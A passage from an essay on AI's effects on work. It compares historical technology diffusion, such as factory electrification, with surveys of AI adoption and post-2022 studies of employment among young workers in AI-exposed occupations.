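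Spending patterns suggest that demand for human work would grow if everyone became richer. In 2022, American households in the top fifth by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Using data on all consumer spending, Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

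But comparing rich and poor households today may not show what happens when a whole society gets richer. In a reply beneath Imas's essay, Philip Trammell points out that the rich have outspent the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, still spend almost nothing on them. He thinks this is mainly because inventors kept coming up with other things to buy. An American on $40,000 today has perhaps forty times the average income of medieval England but does not live like a medieval lord with forty times his neighbours' income, because the lord could spend his money on servants and musicians but not on cars or phones.

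AI would probably speed up the invention of new products, so this objection is serious. Hubmer's own results also support it, since the labour share has fallen even though growth shifted spending towards labour-intensive products. Imas replies that people switched from craftsmen's goods to factory-made ones because they were too poor to pay more, and that the preference for human work should return once basic goods cost almost nothing. That is possible, but basic goods such as clothing have long been cheap in the richest countries, so the preference might be expected to have returned there already.

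To compare the two views, suppose 30 of every 100 units of spending go on human services and AI raises total output tenfold. If spending on those services has a long-run income elasticity of 1.2, counting new products, they would make up 48% of spending in the larger economy. If the elasticity is 0.8, which is closer to Trammell's view, they would make up 19%. Even then, spending on human services would be more than six times what it was. If every other worker moved into these services and wages made up the same share of that spending as before, each worker would earn about twice what service workers had earned. A shrinking share of income is therefore compatible with decent pay, as Imas allows when he says that labour's share may fall.

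The calculation assumes that the people who get the extra income spend it roughly as households do now. If most of it went to the owners of AI companies, demand for human services would depend on a small group with limited time to enjoy them. Imas accepts this constraint, but thinks the desire for status is unlimited, so the rich would keep finding people to hire. He is less hopeful about poorer countries that depend on making standard goods for rich ones. Their workers would lose those customers to machines, and demand for human services in rich countries would create few jobs for them.

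## Measurements of how fast technologies spread

Even if plenty of work remains that only people can do, displaced workers need time to move into it. An occupation can shrink slowly without anyone losing a job, because older workers retire and fewer young people replace them.

### How fast an occupation can shrink without layoffs

If a career lasts 40 years, about one worker in 40, or 2.5%, retires each year. An occupation that loses 2.5% of its remaining workers every year and hires nobody halves in about 28 years. The true time would be somewhat shorter, because without recruits the workforce gets older and a larger share of it retires each year. If the workers' ages were evenly spread at the start, half would retire within 20 years.

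To halve in seven years, the occupation would have to shrink by almost 10% a year. Retirement would remove only about 17% of the original workers in that time, so roughly another third would have to leave in mid-career. In some occupations they would leave anyway. Up to 40% of American telephone operators quit every year, so a telephone company could lose half of its operators within two years by not hiring new ones. But in occupations that people usually keep for life, such as accountancy, they would have to find other work at 40 or 50.

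Workers have coped when an occupation declined faster than its workers retired. By Quartz's figures, farming's share of the American workforce fell by about 2% a year between 1900 and 1945, close to the pace of retirement. Between 1945 and 1970 it fell by more than 5% a year, enough to halve it every 12 or 13 years. The number of farm workers fell less steeply because the whole workforce was growing. Pay rose throughout that period because other employers were hiring. A decline at that speed in many large occupations at once would be unprecedented.

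### How long past technologies took to arrive

Economists measure the spread of technology across countries by the *adoption lag*, the number of years between a technology's invention and its first adoption in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average of 45 years.

Most countries have no record of when a technology was first used there, so the two economists inferred the date from how its use grew afterward. Use of a new technology grows quickly at first and then more slowly, because the second version of a machine adds more than the twentieth. If use is still growing quickly in a country, it must have started there recently.

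Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. The average hides a steep fall:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Tractor | 1892 | 65 |
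| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 |

Comin and Hobijn stress that the acceleration runs through the whole two centuries, so it began long before computers. In the newer data, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. Extending that trend to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, gives a lag of about eight years. The most recent lags may be understated, because the 4G figure counts everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

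Adoption lags are a poor guide to job losses, which depend on how long a technology takes to get from arrival to general use. The average lags include poor countries that received a technology long after rich ones. A country with a few hundred tractors also counts as having adopted the tractor, though most American farms didn't get one until decades after tractors went on sale. An AI service that runs over the internet arrives almost everywhere at once, so its adoption lag is close to zero, however long it takes to reach general use.

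### Why factories took 40 years to reorganise around electricity

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of that second delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts running the length of each floor, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Everything turned whenever the engine ran, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole factory.

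American manufacturers began to use electric motors in about 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how they at first replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Motors supplied about 0.3% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1889, more than half by 1919 and 78% by 1929.

The large gains from electricity came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop without stopping the rest. But this meant building a new factory. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that owners waited mainly because their old plants still worked and replacing them would not have been profitable. Electricity from central power stations also stayed fairly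 expensive until the First World War.

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. In Devine's figures, factory output rose by 64% over that decade while hours worked fell by 5%.

The delay lasted a generation, but the reorganisation took about ten years, and factories as a whole stopped adding labour in that time. Even so, real hourly pay in industry was 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright link the rise most directly to the end of mass immigration from Europe. If they are right, scarce labour protected workers during the reorganisation, as slow diffusion had before it.

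### Whether slow growth limited job losses

The Economist argues that job destruction was slow because the leading economy grew slowly. Even steam spread gradually. In 1830 the steam engines in use in Britain had a total of about 160,000 horsepower, about as much as 1,000 modern cars.

If output per worker grows by 2.5% a year, Robert Gordon's historical ceiling for growth in income per person, and customers buy no more than before, firms need about 2.4% fewer workers each year. Roughly that share of workers retires each year, so in the past an economy could have absorbed the *average* loss without any new demand. If output per worker grew by 10% a year, firms would need 9% fewer workers each year, and new demand would have to make up nearly all the difference between that loss and retirements.

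Averages don't show trades like handloom weaving, where one group bore the whole loss. They also don't show when losses happen. According to The Economist, almost all the routine jobs America has lost disappeared during recessions.

A more basic objection is that a country can lose jobs quickly without growing quickly. If machines replaced a tenth of all workers at 95% of the cost, employers would save very little. If those workers then found no other work, income per person would hardly change, although output per remaining worker would rise by 11%. Slow growth in income per person since 1300 limits how fast jobs could have disappeared only because displaced workers, or their children, kept finding other work. The growth record is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because the argument partly assumes what it is supposed to explain, that displaced workers find new jobs.

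### When workers have to wait for the next generation

Workers may adjust slowly even when a technology spreads fast. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared the factory innovations of the early 1900s with the spread of computing and communications after 1980. For each period, they identified the American occupations that depended most on the industries using the new technology, then followed employment in those occupations for 40 years.

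After 1900, men moved quickly into the favoured occupations, and the response of men aged 16 to 29 was only 21% larger than that of men aged 30 to 64. After 1980, pay in the favoured occupations rose within a decade, but their employment didn't grow faster than elsewhere until after 2000. Nearly all the growth then came from younger workers, whose response was 124% larger than that of older workers. Because pay rose early, employers must already have wanted more of these workers, so a slow rise in demand can't explain the delay in employment.

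The three economists' explanation is that factory jobs in 1900 involved tasks much like those men already did on farms and building sites, while the jobs that grew with computers were unlike most others. A farmhand could learn factory work in weeks or months, but few 45-year-old machinists became systems analysts. The evidence on tasks is the weakest part of the study, because nobody recorded detailed task data in 1900 and the economists had to apply later descriptions to the earlier jobs.

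Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?* reports that the researchers think it is too early to say which pattern AI will follow. People can instruct AI in ordinary language, which suggests the factory pattern. But the study covers moves into occupations that a technology expands, and using a chatbot in one's present job is not such a move. If the occupations that AI expands require years of training, most of their recruits will be young, and the transition could take decades even if firms install the software quickly. Older workers whose jobs disappeared in the meantime would gain little.

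### How many people and firms use AI

The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on a survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the answers for all businesses, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) charts them by firm size. The Atlanta Fed surveys senior executives, and Jeffrey Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares that survey with the others.

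| What the survey counts | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% (Aug 2024) | 62% (May 2026) | St. Louis Fed |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% (Aug 2024) | 45% (May 2026) | St. Louis Fed |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | 8% (mid-2025) | 16% (Jul–Sep 2026) | Gallup |
| Businesses that use AI | 17.3% (Nov 2025) | 24.6% (early Oct 2026) | Kent Applied |
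| Businesses with 250 or more staff that use AI | about 30% (Feb 2026) | 40.7% (early Oct 2026) | Willison |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | – | 78% (Nov 2025) | Jeffrey Allen |

All of these figures could be right at once, because they measure different things. Imagine ten firms with 100 workers between them. Nine have two workers each and don't use AI. The tenth has 82 workers, and half of them use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 41% of workers use it, and 82% of workers work for a firm that uses it. If each user spends two hours of a 40-hour week on it, AI is involved in about 2% of working time.

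In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, while 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. Jeffrey Allen attributes much of the disagreement between the surveys to this uneven distribution.

Firm size explains only part of the gap between the two business surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the Census data for the months around the end of 2025, when 18% of firms used AI. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure to 32%, still far below the executives' 78%. Most of the gap must come from the questions and from who answers them. Executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI, while the person who fills in a Census form may count only substantial use or not know that colleagues use it.

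Small changes in a survey's wording also change the measured rate of adoption a lot. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes had risen from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. When the Bureau asked about "any of its business functions" instead, the share jumped to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the form has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", which it explains was formerly called AI. Nobody yet knows how this will affect the answers.

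Short movements in these surveys are therefore weak evidence. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing that large companies' reported AI use had slipped from about 14% to 12%, which suggested they were giving up on it. Large firms' use, as measured by the new question, has since risen by about ten percentage points in eight months. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) notes that some workplace surveys have also shown declines in use, and these deserve the same caution.

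### Hours of use and effects on output

AI use is widespread but mostly shallow. The St. Louis Fed showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the share of people doing a task who use AI for it is above half for fewer than 3% of tasks, and above 70% for none.

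Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three.

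Tabarrok's figures show that the share of American businesses using AI, as measured by the old survey question, rose from about 5% in early 2024 to about 10% in late 2025. Yet the share reporting that AI had increased or reduced their workforce fell from 5.4% in early 2024 to 4.3% two years later. In national statistics, Stanford's tracker shows no break so far in the growth of total factor productivity. An Atlanta Fed working paper described by TechInformed did find gains in labour productivity. These varied between industries, and firms expected them to be strongest in finance and highly skilled services.

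To compare AI with electricity fairly, we have to use the same measure for both. A factory with a single motor in 1889 would have counted as an adopter in a Census-style survey, although motors supplied only 0.3% of factory power. The nearest AI equivalent to share of factory power is share of working time. If the executives' 4% is roughly right for office workers in general, AI reached a greater depth of use in about three years than the motor did in six. That 4% is still far below the 50% to 80% of factory power that motors supplied when factory productivity took off.

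Hours of use are also becoming a worse measure of how much work AI does. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps without supervision. A programmer who spends ten minutes instructing one may receive work that would have taken a day, but a survey would record only ten minutes of use. If agents improve, people's hours of use could stay flat or fall while AI does far more of the work.

### The case that AI will spread slowly

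The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods can improve within months, but organisations take longer to change their habits, rules and staffing. They also note that although surveys from August 2024 found wide use of generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

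Part of their argument is about reliability. An agent that gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and doesn't notice its mistakes, finishes a 20-step job correctly only about 36% of the time. Employers who would be liable for the errors will keep a person in charge, as hospitals do with radiologists.

Rules also slow adoption, and the St. Louis Fed's data support this. Given the work medical secretaries do, one would expect 61% of them to use AI, but only 16.8% do. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules matter and mistakes have serious consequences.

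Firms also have to reorganise, as factories did. Bonney and colleagues found that 2% of the firms using AI had cut staff because of it. Employment declines were associated with building AI into business functions and investing in new ways of operating. After controlling for these, they found no such link for workers' use of AI on individual tasks. This is only a correlation, and struggling firms may be the ones that reorganise, but it fits the history of electricity. Giving workers chatbots without reorganising the firm is similar to attaching an electric motor to a factory's old shafts.

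### The case that AI will spread fast

Factories were slow to adopt electricity mainly because each manufacturer had to scrap a working plant and build another. That reason doesn't apply to AI in the same way, because an office can use the computers it already has. The new capital is in data centres, which a few companies pay for. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested a combined $412 billion in 2025, about 1.3% of American national income, according to TechInformed. Their data centres resemble the central power stations that made electricity cheap after 1914.

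AI can also do part of the reorganising. Old software is one of the main obstacles to changing how firms work, because replacing it used to take years. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by the programmer Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The engineer who led the work thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

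These cases make it hard to argue that integration must take decades, at least for software. But programmers can quickly check a new program by running the same tests on it and the old one. A hospital that changes how it discharges patients has no such test, and its staff, insurers and regulators all have to agree to the change. The argument for slow diffusion is therefore strongest for work where errors are dangerous or the law requires a person, and weakest for on-screen work that software can check.

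Experience may also speed the spread of AI. The St. Louis Fed found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, while age, education and sex explained little of the difference between workers. This suggests that people who started in 2025 and 2026 will use it for more tasks as they gain experience, and that older workers may slow adoption less than they did with computers.

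### What data would decide between them

Both sides would expect wide but shallow use of AI at this stage. Electricity was also used this way for decades before factories reorganised, so we cannot tell from today's small effects on output whether the large ones are two or twenty years away.

A better test is the share of tasks for which most workers use AI. If it rose from under 3% to 20% or 30% within two or three years, reliability problems and regulation would be slowing adoption less than Narayanan and Kapoor think. Jeffrey Allen notes that researchers still know little about how much AI processing users buy and what they use it for. Figures from AI companies on work that agents finish without supervision would fill the largest gap in the data, because surveys of people's hours will miss that work.

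Growth in output per hour in each industry would show whether firms are reorganising. The executives forecast a rise of 1.4% over three years, or less than 0.5% a year, which workers could easily adjust to. Growth above 5% a year across most industries, as in American factories in the 1920s, would mean that the fast phase had begun.

The most useful figure for workers is how fast each occupation is shrinking compared with how fast people leave it voluntarily. Retirements can account for a fall of 2% or 3% a year. A fall of 10% a year in occupations that people usually keep for life would mean that AI was displacing workers faster than generations replace one another, and it would then matter a great deal whether people over 30 were moving into growing occupations.

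## Labour-market data since 2022

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. Economists can now use data on jobs, pay and unemployment since then to take a first look at whether generative AI is displacing workers, and whether the people affected find other work. Most studies rank occupations by *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI can do or is used for, and compare outcomes for workers near the top and bottom of the ranking.

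### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

The researchers found no economy-wide displacement. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. There was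 no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Employers reduced young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations mostly by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Base pay barely changed.

Employment trends also differed by how people used AI. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on what people ask its model Claude to do, separating requests that hand over a task from those that ask for help with one. Young workers' employment fell where handing over tasks was common. One standard deviation more of this use was associated with about 10% lower employment among young workers, and the association weakened steadily with age. Where people mostly used Claude for help, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

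The same figures show some reabsorption. The exposed occupations employed 57% of the age group in 2022, so their decline alone would have cut the group's employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset roughly two-thirds of that, and the group's total employment fell by about 2%. But every older age group gained jobs over the same period, so young workers still fared worse than older ones. The payroll records also can't identify graduates who wanted to be programmers but took other jobs.

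Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas economists Atkinson and Yamco found in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that employment fell with exposure only among younger workers. They inferred that the effect on total unemployment was slight at most. Tucker Smith (2026), also of the Dallas Fed, concluded in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

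### Interest rates, the hiring boom and education

The main rival explanation is that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply from 2022, just as firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Firms that want to save money usually stop recruiting first, which hurts beginners most. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) drew on the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's collection of reports from businesses. In January 2026 those businesses described AI's effect on employment as limited so far and expected it to grow in the coming years, though one IT firm had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead.

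The timing partly supports this explanation. Brookings cites a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet in which job advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so few firms could have been replacing staff with it. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' worsening position between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in job openings of all kinds. It also attributes a meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly among new graduates.

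Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a measure of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The table shows how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI lagged behind that in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018.

| Differences between occupations allowed for | Gap, percentage points | Likely range |
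|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Education is a much more serious problem for the AI explanation, because allowing for it halves the gap and leaves a range that includes zero.

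This may mean that something other than AI hurt young graduates, who fill most exposed jobs. Or AI may have hurt them because they do graduate work, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. A general hiring slump could also produce the first result. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and an age group made up of recent entrants shrinks quickly when recruitment stops. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. This makes it less likely that education alone explains the divergence, but the estimate is still imprecise.

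The sample raises other doubts. ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations, and a fixed set of firms leaves out those that opened or closed. The gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, though the gap was back to roughly its earlier level by November 2022. The paper calls its results descriptive and does not claim to measure AI's effect.

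The next upturn could help to separate the explanations. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) saw mounting evidence in September that the American labour market was regaining momentum. If hiring recovers and young people in exposed occupations catch up, interest rates and the end of the boom were probably the main cause. If they don't catch up, AI becomes the more likely cause.

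### Longer searches for work

Unemployment can rise because the unemployed take longer to find work, even if the rate of job loss stays the same. Suppose 1.5% of workers leave their jobs for unemployment each month, and 30% of the unemployed find work. Unemployment settles at about 4.8%, where the flows in and out are equal. If only 25% of the unemployed find work each month and the rate of job loss doesn't change, it settles at about 5.7%.

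In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI is better able to do, especially among young workers. Flows in and out of unemployment show that people in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, rather than losing jobs faster.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond tried to estimate how much AI has contributed to longer job searches. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* that job-finding rates fell most among people with stable work histories and people from exposed occupations. In *Aggregate or Structural?* they weighted each group by its share of the unemployed. Less exposed workers accounted for about half of the total decline between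 July 2023 and March 2026. Workers with stable histories in exposed occupations had the steepest fall, but accounted for at most about a third of the total because they were a small group.

Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is driving the unusual part of the decline and that a generally weak market explains most of the rest. The conclusion about AI is the less secure of the two, because they infer it from exposed workers falling behind, and anything else that hit the same workers would produce the same pattern. They also rank occupations by AI exposure using a score from 2020, before modern chatbots.

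The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reached a different result on unemployment itself. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Kaymak's result may differ because of a different exposure ranking or different comparison dates. However, Brookings reports that an earlier study, on which SIEPR's figures build, found broadly the same result with several rankings, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

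There may have been some layoffs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows unemployment insurance claims, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Insurance claims have the opposite limitation to payrolls. They capture people who lose a job, but a graduate who has never had one usually can't claim.

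Long job searches make it harder for displaced workers to be reabsorbed, because people who are out of work for six months or more often struggle to find another job. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the long-term unemployment rate has been stable since August 2025, but that in most age and education groups the long-term unemployed make up a larger share of job seekers than before the pandemic. Graduates are still less likely than others to be among them, though their advantage is shrinking.

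### The graduates of summer 2026

Unemployment rates by occupation are based on people's last job, so they leave out anyone looking for a first one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided this by counting all Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market and their unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

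Unemployment among these graduates did not spike compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Official unemployment counts only people who have recently searched for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking. That added almost two percentage points to the rate, but the broader rate still did not rise significantly in 2026.

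This is the strongest evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment. It is weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because the earlier summers used for comparison are also part of the AI period. In the payroll data, the shortfall had reached 15% by July 2025 and widened by only four points over the following year. Even if every additional missing worker had become unemployed, the unemployment rate for the whole age group would have risen by roughly two points, and by less if some found other jobs. A survey that reaches few recent graduates could miss a rise that small. The survey also counts a graduate who takes a restaurant job as employed.

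### Job advertisements and missing office jobs

Most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots, or doesn't distinguish them from agents. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, tried to isolate the effect of agents. They used records from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure how much text the models processed each week in responses that ended by calling an outside tool, such as one that runs code.

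The economists then estimated each listed company's exposure from its share price. A company counts as more exposed if its shares did better than expected from the overall market's movements in weeks when the use of AI agents grew quickly. This assumes that investors have some knowledge of which firms agents will help. As a check, the economists found that the more exposed firms later mentioned AI agents more often in official filings and calls with investors.

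Finally, they matched the companies to 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. The economists also compared companies before and after September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent Claude Code. More and less exposed companies had advertised at similar rates before the release, but over the next six months growth was 4.7% lower for companies one standard deviation more exposed. Companies cut back on junior jobs, while the effect on senior ones was statistically insignificant. Advertised wages did not fall.

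The before-and-after comparison makes this more convincing than a simple correlation, and the pattern by seniority agrees with the payroll data. But each exposure estimate rests on about 26 weeks of share prices, which respond to many things besides agents. The largest effect was in health care, which is hard to explain because two-thirds of the sampled use on OpenRouter was for coding and agent workflows, and medical secretaries, for example, use AI much less than their tasks would suggest. The exposure measure may be picking up something else.

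Borri and colleagues also found that the usual rankings of occupations by exposure, including the one behind the 19% shortfall, were poor predictors of these companies' job advertising. Advertisements also don't always lead to hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI makes it easier to post jobs that an employer doesn't seriously intend to fill.

A broader estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job data, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued along its 2005–2019 path. The two organisations say the shortfall comes from workers never being hired rather than from layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its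 recent average in industries where AI is widespread, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The 1.5 million gap depends on the assumed trend, and it disappears if white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI. The researchers name interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes. White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while other employment grew by 4.4 million, a comparison that doesn't depend on a trend. Jobs exist elsewhere, but the totals don't track whether would-be office workers are taking them or what they earn.

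### Pay and hours in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark about their chatbot use and linked the answers to monthly government records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. They compared how earnings and hours changed for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and for those that hadn't. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on either measure.

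By then, workers reported that AI helped them, and employers had created new tasks, such as overseeing AI and fitting it into existing routines. These tasks are a small sign of the reinstatement effect within existing workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that some people who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful, though too few did so to change the average.

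*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the paper, also found no effect in occupations with flexible pay or in early-career jobs, so Denmark's slow wage adjustment may not explain the result. A more important limitation is that economists can't detect a change that affects both adopters and non-adopters by comparing the two groups. If clients started doing their own copywriting with AI, copywriters at every firm would suffer whether or not they used it themselves. The records also end before agents were common. On OpenRouter, agents accounted for 0.3% of the text that models processed in January 2025 and 77% in September 2026.

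In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, with no effect on employment. The losses were largest among service workers and the lowest paid, while top earners showed no significant change. Wages for low-paid Americans grew unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so part of this slowdown may be a return to normal. The result also fits poorly with the payroll data, in which base pay hardly moved. It deserves less weight than the studies that follow individuals or firms.

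### Why these results can all be true

Employment in one occupation can fall well behind employment in another while total employment stays the same. Suppose two occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have entered the first enter the second instead. The first now employs 90 and the second 110, so the first is 18% behind, but nobody is out of work. The payroll study's falls of 11% and rises of 10% are close to these numbers, so its 19% shortfall does not by itself show how many people AI has left without jobs.

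The group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and only about half of them work in exposed occupations. If the 19% shortfall were entirely a loss of jobs, it would reduce total employment by about 1%, which could easily go unnoticed in national totals. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection in October 2026 between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly coincided with AI's arrival either. One would expect these results whether AI had no effect or affected only beginners.

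Hiring falls before layoffs rise because hiring fewer people is a cheaper way to shrink than dismissing staff. A firm with 100 employees might have 20 leave each year. If AI lets it manage with 90, it can hire 10 people instead of 20 and dismiss nobody. Its need for labour has fallen by 10%, but its job openings have halved. Job seekers take longer to find work, while existing staff notice little. The firm needs layoffs only if it wants to shrink by more than 20% in a year.

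This can also explain why job finding has slowed while separations haven't risen. But a firm worried about interest rates would cut hiring in the same way, so the pattern doesn't identify the cause.

### Comparison with the telephone operators

As with telephone operators, much of the adjustment to AI has come from young people not entering the affected occupations. But dial telephones hurt the women already working as operators more than the would-be entrants, who found other work. So far AI has had nearly the opposite effect, with experienced workers keeping their jobs and entrants struggling.

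One reason may be that AI does the beginner's part of many jobs before it does the rest. In the payroll data, young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on *codified* knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on *tacit* knowledge, which people learn by practice. Experienced workers start out as beginners, so firms that stop hiring beginners may later run short of skilled staff. The shortage would give firms a reason to hire beginners again, unless AI learns the tacit part first.

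The operator study is also easier to interpret, because cities that hadn't yet switched showed what would have happened otherwise. ChatGPT became available in every American city on the same day, so economists have to compare occupations instead, and occupations differ in education, sensitivity to interest rates and much else. Better data may narrow the range of estimates, but they can't provide a comparison group of cities without ChatGPT.

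### Evidence about the three conditions

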